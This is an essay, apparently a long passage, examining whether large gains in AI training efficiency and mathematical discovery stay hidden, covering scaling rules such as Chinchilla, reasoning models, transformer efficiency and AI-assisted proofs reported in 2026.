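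People disagree about how long this would have taken without OpenAI. Some think it would have taken years, because no other organisation with the money believed in the idea. Others point out that models were growing anyway and that hardware was getting cheaper. Sevilla and Roldán estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train notable models was growing about 4.1-fold a year, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes about twenty months.

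GPT-3, like the Manhattan Project, was a jump in spending more than in efficiency. It is a good reason not to assume that somebody has already paid for every promising experiment, but it is much weaker evidence about whether researchers had overlooked a cheaper way to train.

### A wrong rule that everybody followed

The companies that copied GPT-3 also copied a mistake. With a fixed amount of compute, a company can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues worked out how the best balance changes as compute grows, and concluded that most of any increase should go into a larger model. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that size and text should grow equally:

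| | Kaplan's rule (2020) | Hoffmann's rule (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Best model size grows as compute to the power | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Best amount of text grows as compute to the power | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| With ten times the compute, enlarge the model | 5.4 times | 3.2 times |
| With ten times the compute, increase the text | 1.9 times | 3.2 times |

To test the new rule, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model from the same company, DeepMind:

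| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens of text | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | About 1 | 20 |
| Score on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |

Forecasters had expected the best MMLU score to reach only 63.4 per cent by June 2023, and Chinchilla beat that more than a year early. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because Chinchilla also had a better procedure for adjusting its parameters. But most of the difference makes sense from a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their results, with N for parameters and D for tokens:

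loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the lowest possible loss, since nobody can predict text perfectly. For Gopher, limited size adds 0.05 to the loss and limited text adds 0.25, so DeepMind had trained a huge model on too little text. For Chinchilla, the two terms are 0.08 and 0.16. By this formula, a well-balanced model could have matched Gopher with about a quarter of the compute, which is two years of progress if efficiency doubles every year.

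Kaplan's team had gone wrong partly because it underestimated short training runs. Training adjusts a model's parameters in large steps at first and in smaller ones later, and the small steps at the end refine the model. The team used the same schedule of step sizes for all its models and estimated what shorter runs would achieve from measurements taken partway through. Those measurements came before the small final steps, so they made short runs look worse than they were. Most of the models were also small, many with under 100 million parameters, and were a poor guide to models a thousand times larger.

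The mistake lasted two years because a team can usually afford to train a model as large as GPT-3 only once, so it has to trust an existing rule for balancing model size against training data. GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Gopher all used about 300 billion tokens, and the model with 530 billion parameters used 270 billion. On the question of balance, these models were closer to one attempt than to four separate ones.

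The rule was also nearly right where it was cheap to test. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give a formula for how much compute developers would save by switching from Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's:

| Compute for the training run | Saving from the switch |
|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.2-fold |
| 10²² FLOP | 3.4-fold |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 18-fold |

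These figures assume that developers followed Kaplan's rule exactly. In practice they built smaller models than the rule called for. Under the rule, Gopher would have had about 800 billion parameters.

Byrnes suggests that the correction came soon after it began to matter, and that finding it earlier would have required a very expensive set of training runs. This is mostly fair, but by Hoffmann's formula, a well-balanced model could have matched GPT-3 with about a third of the compute, so the correction already mattered in 2020.

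Twenty tokens per parameter is the best ratio only if the goal is the lowest loss for a given training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers now deliberately train some models on far more text than that, because a small model is cheaper to run. The 2022 search for the best ratio did not aim to minimize the cost of serving a model to millions of users.

### Rewarding answers that a program can check

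The most recent of these gains is the training behind OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, released by a Chinese company in January 2025. During training, the model writes out a long chain of reasoning about a math or programming problem and then gives an answer. A program checks the answer, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely.

Gundlach and colleagues report Ho and Berg's estimate that the gain from reasoning models was equivalent to using ten times as much pretraining compute, though these models cost much more to run. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) credits reasoning models with faster progress on three of the four capability measures it examined.

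How long had this been possible? Reinforcement learning is decades old, and mathematics problems with known answers are easy to find. But the method needs a model that sometimes succeeds, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. Suppose that training gives the model 16 tries at each problem:

| Chance of solving the problem on one try | Chance of at least one success in 16 tries |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
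| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% |

The weakest of these models can learn from only 2 in 100 problems, while the strongest can learn from 80. So the training could have gone from nearly useless to very useful while the underlying models improved steadily, and a failure with a 2020 model would have been poor evidence about whether the training would work on a 2024 model.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives several reasons to believe this, including that small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones under this kind of training. But nobody has cleanly measured how the benefit changes with compute, so we can't say what year the method first became worthwhile. Byrnes mentions claims that other kinds of training produce equally good reasoning. If those claims are right, the strength of the underlying model was probably a bigger obstacle than the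 lack of one particular method.

Secrecy mattered here too. OpenAI did not publish how it trained o1, whereas DeepSeek described how it trained R1. By the summer of 2024, OpenAI had taught a language model to reason in this way but had not yet released the result, so a sceptic outside the company could have asked why nobody had done it.

### Where did a 22,000-fold gain come from?

Four famous cases can't show how many large gains researchers overlook. A better test is to start from total progress and identify what produced it.

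Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023, halving the compute needed for the same performance about every eight months. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the inventions responsible. They took a small, modern transformer, swapped individual components for older or simpler versions, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most components made less than a twofold difference.

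They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time. At this small scale, all the changes they tested gave a combined gain of 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold, so some of the improvements must have overlapped. Published estimates for changes they didn't test, such as better text, raise the total to about 76-fold, which still leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

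Some evidence supports the sceptic. Researchers publish many improved components, but the typical one helps little. Gundlach and colleagues also cite a 2016 study by Greff and colleagues, which found that many variations on the LSTM brought little benefit. An improvement that works at one model size may not work at another. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) summarises work by Tay and colleagues, which found that designs differ significantly in how their performance changes with scale.

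Most of the missing factor appears when the comparison moves to larger models:

| Where the comparison takes place | Advantage of the transformer over the LSTM |
|---|---|
| Smaller models in the experiments | 7.9-fold |
| Larger models in the experiments | 29-fold |
| Extrapolation to the compute of 2017 | About 77-fold |
| Extrapolation to the compute of 2023 | 352-fold, even with Kaplan's rule for balance |

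This makes the transformer a scale-dependent improvement, one whose advantage grows with the compute used. In the experiments, the part of the loss above the floor fell as compute to the power −0.093 for transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs. To keep up, an LSTM therefore needs a multiple of the transformer's compute that grows as the LSTM's own compute to the power

1 − 0.067 / 0.093 ≈ 0.28

Each time the LSTM's compute goes up a hundredfold, the transformer's advantage grows by a factor of 100^0.28, or about 3.6.

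Gundlach and colleagues reach a total gain of 3,360-fold for 2023 after including the Chinchilla correction and some smaller changes. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88 per cent of that total if every tenfold gain counts equally.

The exact figures are uncertain. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation extends to models that use many thousands of times more compute. If the gap between the two exponents is wrong by a quarter, the total could be anywhere from about 485 to 36,000, even when the curves still fit one of the measured points. The estimate of 22,000 is also uncertain, and Whitfill has argued that it may be about ten times too high. But the same two changes still made up most of the gain across the alternatives tested.

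This weakens one of the sceptic's best pieces of evidence, the steady record of rising efficiency. If companies had adopted the transformer in 2017, bought more chips every year and invented nothing else, their efficiency compared with an LSTM would still have risen every year. Much of the steady rise may therefore come from one invention and a growing budget, rather than from many researchers who each found a small saving. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress has been more uneven than the record suggests, with long periods of small refinements between rare changes of design.

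The switch to the transformer may have been a jump. Ho and colleagues estimated that it improved efficiency about 60-fold, and another group estimated 20- to 50-fold at similar scales. If efficiency doubles every year, a 60-fold gain equals nearly six years of progress.

### A method that fails every cheap test

Scale-dependent improvements can escape a very large search. Suppose that somebody invents a design whose advantage grows as fast as the transformer's did, but which only breaks even with today's best design at 10²⁰ FLOP:

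| Compute that today's design uses | Compute that the new design needs for the same loss |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 3.6 times as much |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | The same |
| 10²² FLOP | About a quarter |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | About a thirteenth |

A thousand researchers could test the design at 10¹⁸ FLOP and all correctly report that it made things worse, but those results would be almost no evidence of how it would work in a run a million times larger. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of methods like this and conclude that a limit on compute would make large gains harder to discover as well as harder to use.

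The example is hypothetical, but mixture-of-experts models show how a test can mislead in a similar way. These models use only some of their parameters for each token, which saves compute. In 2022 Clark and colleagues found that the benefit shrank as models grew. Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out that this analysis, like Kaplan's, had kept the amount of text fixed and so might have underestimated the benefit. Two later studies cited by Forethought estimated savings of 7-fold and 20-fold, and both found that the saving grew with compute. Gundlach and colleagues used a constant factor of two, so they may have undercounted scale-dependent gains.

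Researchers eventually find these methods as compute budgets grow, because more compute makes up for less skill in choosing what to try. Forethought imagines a world where nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026. With that year's compute, even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM so easily that somebody would probably notice.

How abruptly such a gain arrives depends on when people start testing at the right size. If companies' compute grows 4.1-fold a year, a hundredfold increase takes a little over three years. A company that kept trying the hypothetical design on its largest runs would see it go from no advantage to a 3.6-fold advantage over that time, which would be a change in the rate of progress. A jump would occur only if everyone had given up on the design after the small tests and somebody came back to it much later.

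### What many people can test cheaply

Better training text has brought large gains without any famous breakthrough. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose a public training recipe and a public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on different combinations of the two and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. With 10¹⁹ FLOP of compute, newer text made training 12.0 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Over six years, this is equivalent to annual gains of about 51 per cent from text and 24 per cent from recipes.

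The training text used in 2019 came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, about 9 billion tokens. By 2025 researchers were starting from copies of much of the web and training filters to select the text that most improved a model. Anyone with a modest budget can test a new filter, so many people can search at once and build on each other's successes. A 12-fold gain was already possible in 2019, but researchers reached it through a series of smaller improvements.

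Patel and Han warn that the gain from better text may be smaller in large models, which have the capacity to learn from worse text as well. They also think their comparison undervalues work on recipes, which often helped mainly by keeping very large training runs from breaking down. That benefit would not show up in a small model that trains without trouble.

In a rough estimate, Byrnes also attributes the largest share of the gains to better text. GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 to train in 2019, and the programmer Andrej Karpathy can now match it for $73. Byrnes guesses that this 600-fold saving is the product of 8-fold from better text, 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning methods and 2.5-fold from more efficient use of the chips. He stresses that he did not check the breakdown in detail.

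The NanoGPT speedrun is about as close as machine learning gets to an efficient search. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time on eight Nvidia chips, and the code for each record is public. A record-setting run in March 2026 cost around 60 cents at Karpathy's price of about $24 an hour for the same kind of machine.

METR (2026) analysed the first 77 records, which 36 contributors had set in under two years. They cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold improvement, and the average record was less than 5 per cent faster than the one before. The gains came from three sources:

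| Source of the idea | Combined speedup |
|---|---|
| Imported directly from existing research or software | 6.7-fold |
| Adapted from existing work with significant changes | 3.0-fold |
| Invented for the speedrun | 1.6-fold |

So most of the improvement came from catching up with what other researchers already knew. All the new inventions together gave only a 1.6-fold improvement, so no single one can have given more. They include Muon, a method of adjusting parameters, which developers have since used to train some very large models.

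Even in this search, the human contestants failed for months to notice that the software was silently ignoring one setting in the code, until an AI system found the problem. METR also points out that the records leave out every idea that failed, and that tricks for a small model may not help a large one. Contestants training a 60-cent model would also gain nothing from a method that starts to help only at 10²⁴ FLOP.

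Researchers quickly find gains that show up in small models, on a measure everybody accepts, using tools that many people have. "Why hasn't it happened already?" is therefore a strong objection to the claim that a simple change would make small language models ten times cheaper to train, but a much weaker objection to a claimed gain that appears only in the largest runs.

But even the gains that small tests missed have not stayed hidden for long. Researchers had the parts for AlexNet about three years before it was built, and Kaplan's rule lasted two years. A forecaster who thinks a large saving has been available for decades needs to explain why researchers haven't found it, when they usually find such gains within a few years of the last obstacle disappearing.

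## Have the easy discoveries been made, or can AI find more?

For about half a century, engineers have doubled the number of transistors on a computer chip roughly every two years, a pattern called Moore's law. They kept up that pace by hiring more researchers. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated that a doubling takes more than 18 times as many as it did in the early 1970s.

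This is the best-known evidence that people make the easy discoveries first. The model behind it is short:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If chip density grows at the same rate while the number of researchers rises 18-fold, each researcher adds an eighteenth as much to the growth rate. Over about 45 years, that means research productivity halved about every eleven years. Bloom and colleagues also found falling productivity in other industries and in individual firms, and Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews further evidence of the same trend.

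Whether ideas have become harder to find depends on how we measure progress. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that after 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add 32 million times as much density as the first one did. If that takes 18 times as many researchers, each adds nearly two million times as much density as their predecessors did. The absolute and proportional calculations are both correct, but a forecaster who measures jumps in years of progress along an exponential trend needs the proportional one, which shows that research productivity has fallen.

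This is weaker evidence about jumps than it seems, because research productivity is an average and doesn't show whether progress comes in large or small steps. Suppose a thousand engineers used to double the speed of a machine every ten years and now need twenty. They might do it with ten improvements of 7 per cent, or with one invention that doubles the speed. Progress is half as fast as it was in both cases, but in the second the speed still doubles all at once.

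Falling productivity doesn't have to slow progress either. The chip industry kept up its pace by hiring more researchers. By the formula, if the number of researchers suddenly rose 18-fold, the growth rate would rise 18-fold too, at least until they had used up the discoveries within their reach. No chip company could hire that fast, but an AI company might add the equivalent of thousands of researchers in a few months if its models can do the research.

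AI might also make different discoveries from the ones people make. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. They were responding to several well-known researchers who think AI can contribute to research on its own but takes only low-hanging fruit. If the robot can reach two metres, and the human pickers have never bothered with the far end of the orchard, it will bring in a huge harvest in its first week and very little in its third, unless somebody gives it a longer arm. AI companies do the equivalent every few months by releasing more capable models.

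### Could AI research keep speeding itself up?

Unlike chip design, AI research makes a product that can increasingly do the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when this would lead to what they call a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up without more people or chips.

Suppose that the efficiency of AI algorithms stands at 100 and researchers add 50 points a year, which is 50 per cent growth. By the time efficiency reaches 200, better AI models are helping to find improvements, but the easiest improvements are gone. If the yearly gain has risen to 80 points, growth has slowed to 40 per cent, and it will keep slowing if nothing else changes. If the yearly gain has risen to 120 points, growth is 60 per cent and speeding up. For growth to speed up, then, the yearly gain has to rise by a larger percentage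 than efficiency. In older industries, from farming to computer chips, it has risen by much less.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI would pass this threshold if each extra point on an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Using engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they roughly estimate the gain per point at 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, 15 per cent compounds to a fourfold gain in productivity and 9 per cent to a 2.4-fold gain. By this estimate AI research isn't yet sustaining its own acceleration, but the effect has been getting stronger. In a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

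The paper also describes how an acceleration could fizzle out. If AI can reduce only half of the compute used in a training run, then even eliminating that half would only halve the total. Similarly, software that uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can at most double its use of the chip. Either limit would produce what the paper calls a growth spurt. According to the paper, AI will probably help most where results are easy to check, and mathematical proofs are among the easiest.

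### "No one has found a faster algorithm, so none exists"

Mathematics is a good test of what happens when AI does the searching instead of people. Many of its open problems have been public for decades, and nobody needs a laboratory to work on them. A program called Lean can check a suitably written proof line by line. When AI solves several old problems in one year, the cause can't be new equipment or data, as it might be in physics.

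When nobody found a faster algorithm for a mathematical problem, people often concluded that none exists, which would mean nobody could ever find one. After failed searches for a proof, they concluded only that the proof was out of reach.

The bolder conclusion had respectable defenders. Windows on Theory's *Truth vs Proof* (2012) argues that refusing to believe anything until there is a proof means throwing away evidence. It cites a remark by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that in other sciences, P ≠ NP would already count as a law of nature. (P ≠ NP is the claim that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.)

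Computer scientists treated two simpler problems in much the same way. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, as −8, 1 and 7 do in the list −8, −3, 1, 5, 7. The method students learn takes about n² steps for n numbers, so a list ten times as long takes a hundred times as many steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network, and the standard method takes about n³ steps. After decades in which nobody had lowered either exponent, researchers hypothesized that nobody could. They also proved that a faster algorithm for any of a large family of other problems would disprove one of these hypotheses, and took this as a reason to stop looking for such algorithms.

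In October 2026 both hypotheses turned out to be false. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, presented faster algorithms based on a discovery by Anthropic's AI model Claude, which also checked the main results in Lean. The improvement is tiny:

| Problem | Old exponent | New exponent | Saving when n is a million | Value of n at which the work halves |
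|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | 2 | 1.9992 | 1.1% | About 10³⁷⁶ |
| All-pairs shortest paths | 3 | 2.9995 | 0.7% | About 10⁶⁰² |

The universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody will ever have a list long enough to halve the work. The savings in the table also leave out the extra bookkeeping, which would make the new methods slower in practice. A sceptic would have been wrong to say that the exponents could not fall, but would still be right that nobody will soon speed up a real program this way. Alman and Vassilevska Williams expect better exponents. For example, their chain of conversions for 3SUM keeps only a quarter of the available saving, and a known alternative keeps all of it.

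Both problems can be turned into multiplying two grids of numbers, called matrices, when we need only some of the entries in the answer. Working out those entries one by one is too slow, and so is using a fast method to produce all of them. Experts had missed the approach Claude used, which was to take a fast method and remove the steps that contribute only to unwanted entries.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams had already tried similar approaches, using formulas from 1990 among others, and failed. Claude's version starts from a method Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which relies on a 1981 formula by Arnold Schönhage. Unlike most of the alternatives, that formula leaves many steps that can be skipped. The conversions came later, from 2010 onwards for 3SUM and in 2020 for shortest paths, so the complete route had been available for between six and sixteen years.

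Most researchers had also treated fast matrix multiplication as a finished tool, to use without looking inside. That habit was their bad solvent.

An Anthropic employee was using an internal Claude model to explore open problems in cryptography, and asked it to check and improve some constructions that are secure only if a related problem is hard. The model instead found this algorithm, which solves the related problem faster. It worked without human input and wrote 16 million tokens.

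Six weeks after the announcement, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) described another fast 3SUM algorithm, which takes about five pages to explain. The algorithm's main technique had appeared in a 2010 paper on a different subject, and a researcher had circulated some related ideas at a workshop in 2022. The 2026 paper also refuted the corresponding hypothesis for five numbers, seven numbers and every larger odd count, a question Alman and Vassilevska Williams had left open.

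A short proof can be hard to find, but these four people found theirs within weeks of learning the hypothesis was false, using tools specialists already knew. The hypothesis had probably discouraged people from trying.

Later in October an OpenAI model refuted a more important assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, in a proof checked with Lean. Suppose we have to set switches on or off to satisfy a list of conditions. Roughly, the hypothesis held that in the worst case, each extra switch multiplies the work by at least some fixed factor. According to Yang (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破*, hundreds of papers had relied on the hypothesis, and OpenAI asked two of the three people who proposed it to help examine and explain the result. Turning the result into useful algorithms will take much more work.

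### "No one has found a proof, so it is out of reach"

In 2002 the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture. It concerns problems like choosing one of many colours for each guest at a party to wear, given rules for pairs of guests such as "if Ann wears red, Ben wears blue". Each rule pairs every colour Ann might wear with exactly one colour for Ben. If all the rules can be satisfied, it is easy to do so by trying each colour for Ann and using the rules to work out everyone else's. Khot conjectured that if only 99 per cent of the rules can be satisfied, satisfying even 1 per cent can be extremely hard when there are enough colours.

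The conjecture, which went unproven for 24 years, matters because it implies that for many practical problems, the approximate answers we can already compute are about as good as any fast method can give.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a proof written by an AI model, along with a version checked in Lean. It was one of 372 results released that day, according to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as the two had known each other. She said the AI's text read as if its writer were on psychedelics. Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs so far.

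The 24 years of failure were good evidence that a proof needed something human specialists didn't have, but they gave little indication of when one would be found, because that depended on how soon a different kind of searcher would start looking.

Human researchers had also been getting closer. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer, an MIT mathematician who had spent seven years on related problems, had recently proved a weaker statement with two doctoral students. They were still writing it up when they heard a rumour about OpenAI's proof, and they posted a 95-page manuscript three days later. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) calls their result a milestone in its own right.

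The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, are a similar case. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the equations can "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow reaches infinite speed. The question was one of seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars since 2000. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had proved they can, and Scientific American reported that the company had certified the proof in Lean. The proof applies to a fluid pushed by a smooth outside force. That month, Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours.

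Specialists had some warning that this problem might be solved, even though the list of prize problems had shown no progress on it for 26 years. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had realised that an often-overlooked part of the equations might be enough to make them break down. According to Scientific American, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge took up this approach with the help of Anthropic's models, and proved in August that a simpler set of equations, for fluids without friction, blows up. Buckmaster says OpenAI took on the larger problem after learning of their work, which OpenAI denies. Either way, the final proof followed related work by human mathematicians.

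In August, after OpenAI's models had solved ten other major problems, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that the company had tried more without success, including the Millennium problems. His comment, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, ended with the word "yet". OpenAI's failure to solve any Millennium problem remained accurate evidence about its AI for roughly a month.

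AI can also combine knowledge from distant fields, an advantage that more human specialists wouldn't provide. In May 2026 an OpenAI model refuted a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane. According to Quanta Magazine, the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and people substantially improved the result within weeks. If hardly any human knows both branches well, eighty years of attempts by people who know one of them are little evidence of what somebody who knows both could do.

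### Ciphers that nobody has broken

Much of the cryptography that protects the internet depends on problems that people have tried and failed to solve quickly. The RSA cipher, for example, is safe only if nobody can quickly find the two large prime numbers that somebody multiplied to make a longer one. Nobody has proved that this is hard. People trust it partly because capable attackers with a great deal to gain have tried for decades and have not announced a fast method.

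That is better evidence than most failed searches provide, although a spy agency that broke a cipher would keep quiet about it.

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reported that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography now used on the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the American government first, and did not name the algorithms or explain their methods. They said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

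It is too early to call this a jump. In cryptography, a weakness can be anything from a complete break to an attack that is slightly faster than expected, and an improvement like the one for 3SUM would not put bank accounts at risk. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard version of RSA. Still, both companies now plan to make their own switch to the newer standards sooner, in the first half of 2027, which suggests that they consider the problem more than theoretical.

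Luck is also a less likely explanation because two companies found weaknesses separately. Past failures to break ciphers were mainly evidence about human attackers with ordinary computers, so a cipher's safety record from before 2026 should now count for less, even if no AI has found anything wrong with it.

### What AI still hasn't found

Yam News reported in late November 2026 that P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, and half of a problem about quantum physics were still open. Some questions close to the new algorithms also remain open. For instance, nobody knows how to tell in much fewer than n² steps whether any three of n points lie on a straight line, although that problem looks a lot like 3SUM.

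We should also be careful about counting successes. OpenAI released 372 results but didn't publish a list of every problem its models had attempted, so we can't work out a success rate. Huxiu reports that OpenAI withdrew three of its manuscripts and repaired 14 the next day because of errors with plus and minus signs. The results that Lean has checked don't have this problem.

Elliptic curves show another kind of limit. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2x + 1, and its rank measures how rich a supply it has of solutions that are whole numbers or fractions. Nobody knows whether there is a maximum rank. In November 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* described how AI-assisted searches had raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32 since August, using a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies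 pioneered in 2006.

The record took 18 years to rise from 28 to 29, and then AI helped raise it three more steps in about three months by pushing an old technique further. That is a large, sudden advance if we measure progress by the record, but we still don't know whether ranks have a limit.

### Has the overall rate of discovery gone up?

Famous successes can't show whether discovery in general has sped up. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looks for changes in slope in every public record of discoveries its researchers could find.

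The clearest change is in software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use. The last column below shows how 2026 would compare with 2025 if the pace held all year:

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026, up to | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (late June) | 8.3 times |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (early August) | 10.9 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (early August) | 2.8 times |
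| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (mid-August) | 2.5 times |

AI gets explicit credit for finding 15 of cURL's 36 flaws but only 37 of Firefox's 342. AI may have found some of the others without being credited, or more people may have been looking. Many of the new finds are also minor. Disclosed flaws rose by 45 per cent in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, but flaws that attackers were known to have used rose by only 10 per cent. That gap may narrow, because attacks often come months after a flaw becomes public.

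METR found that progress in mathematics has probably sped up, though the acceleration is hard to measure. Researchers posted 743 combinatorics papers to the main preprint server in July 2026, up from 377 in January. More papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries, and *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found in June that papers did not seem to contain more theorems, tables or figures than before. METR also looked at well-known lists of open problems and found three problems that AI had helped to solve in 2026. On one of the lists, by the mathematician Ben Green, just under two of the hundred or so problems had previously been solved each year.

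METR saw no clear acceleration in seven measures of algorithmic efficiency. For example, the chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and only one small change to it is credited to a language model. METR found this puzzling because AI had been setting records on individual optimisation problems since January. METR suggests that people may be spending far more on searching for security flaws, and that AI companies may be keeping their own efficiency gains secret.

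One of those seven flat measures, the exponent for multiplying two large square matrices (lower is better), soon fell again. Researchers had lowered it from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990, but only to 2.3713 by 2024. Then OpenAI's October release included a proof that it is at most 9/4, or 2.25. In *OpenAI Math Collection*, Fortnow (2026) lists the result and warns that some of the proofs without a Lean version could have problems.

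If the new exponent holds, the size of the jump depends on which trend it is compared with. It is about 13 years early at the average rate since 1969, but nearly a thousand years early at the rate since 1990. METR correctly concluded in August that there was no sign of acceleration, but that didn't indicate what would happen in October.

### Why had language models discovered nothing?

In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked a version of the sceptic's question about AI itself. He said that language models had memorised almost every known fact, yet as far as he knew they had not "made a single new discovery". If memorising those facts were enough to make discoveries, the models would surely have made some by then.

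It was a fair question, and the answer seems to be that knowing the facts wasn't enough. METR suggests that the change may have come when companies moved from training models mainly on human writing to also training them on tasks with checkable results. If so, the models of early 2025 couldn't yet make much use of what they knew, and their failure was weak evidence about later models.

Even people who followed AI closely soon had outdated views of what it could do. The Algorithmic Bridge recalls that in January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt judged AI capable of solving roughly contest-level problems. AI settled the Erdős conjecture four months later.

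AI went from no discoveries to helping solve a Millennium Prize problem in seventeen months, with several steps in between. It reached gold-medal standard in a school contest in July 2025, then solved some lesser-known research problems, then Erdős's conjecture, then the ten major problems of August 2026. In November it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which Byrnes had used as an example of a hard problem. This progress is closer to a very steep slope than a jump, and it fits Christiano's claim that weaker versions come first, though the earlier steps gave a much shorter warning than most people expected.

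Patel's view has since changed. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November 2026, Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

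In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published the same month, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give a reason to doubt that other fields will follow so quickly. They expect AI to keep improving fast but see a "growing chasm" between how well it does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. An AI can try a thousand proofs overnight and learn which of them work, but it can't experiment that way with running a hospital.

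AI research falls between mathematics and running a hospital in how easily results can be checked. It is much closer to mathematics, because researchers can measure whether a new method helped at the end of a training run, but a full-scale run costs far more than checking a proof. If Patel's comparison with mathematics is right, it should apply first to improvements that AI can test in small, cheap experiments.

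## What explains the faster AI progress since 2024?

AI progress has sped up at least twice since 2024. Test scores began to rise faster when companies introduced reasoning models, and OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in early 2026. If researchers had already found every large gain within reach, we would not expect either speedup unless they had recently gained a new ability or started spending more. The sceptic's argument therefore depends on where the extra progress came from.

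### Did reasoning models cause a jump?

In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of AI capability. The first was its own capabilities index, which combines many tests into a single score (Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets about 130 and GPT-5 about 150). The second was METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The other two were an index of mathematics tests and WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning problems.

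A flexible enough curve can fit almost any past data, so Epoch AI judged eight kinds of curve by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. The curves ranged from a single straight line to one that reaches infinity on a particular date. For its own index, Epoch fitted each curve to the scores of models released up to June 2024, predicted the scores of later models, and measured the error. It then added the next model and repeated this. The main comparison used predictions up to six months ahead.

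Epoch AI found that two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted progress best on every measure except WeirdML. The line for reasoning models starts higher, showing a jump, and rises two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

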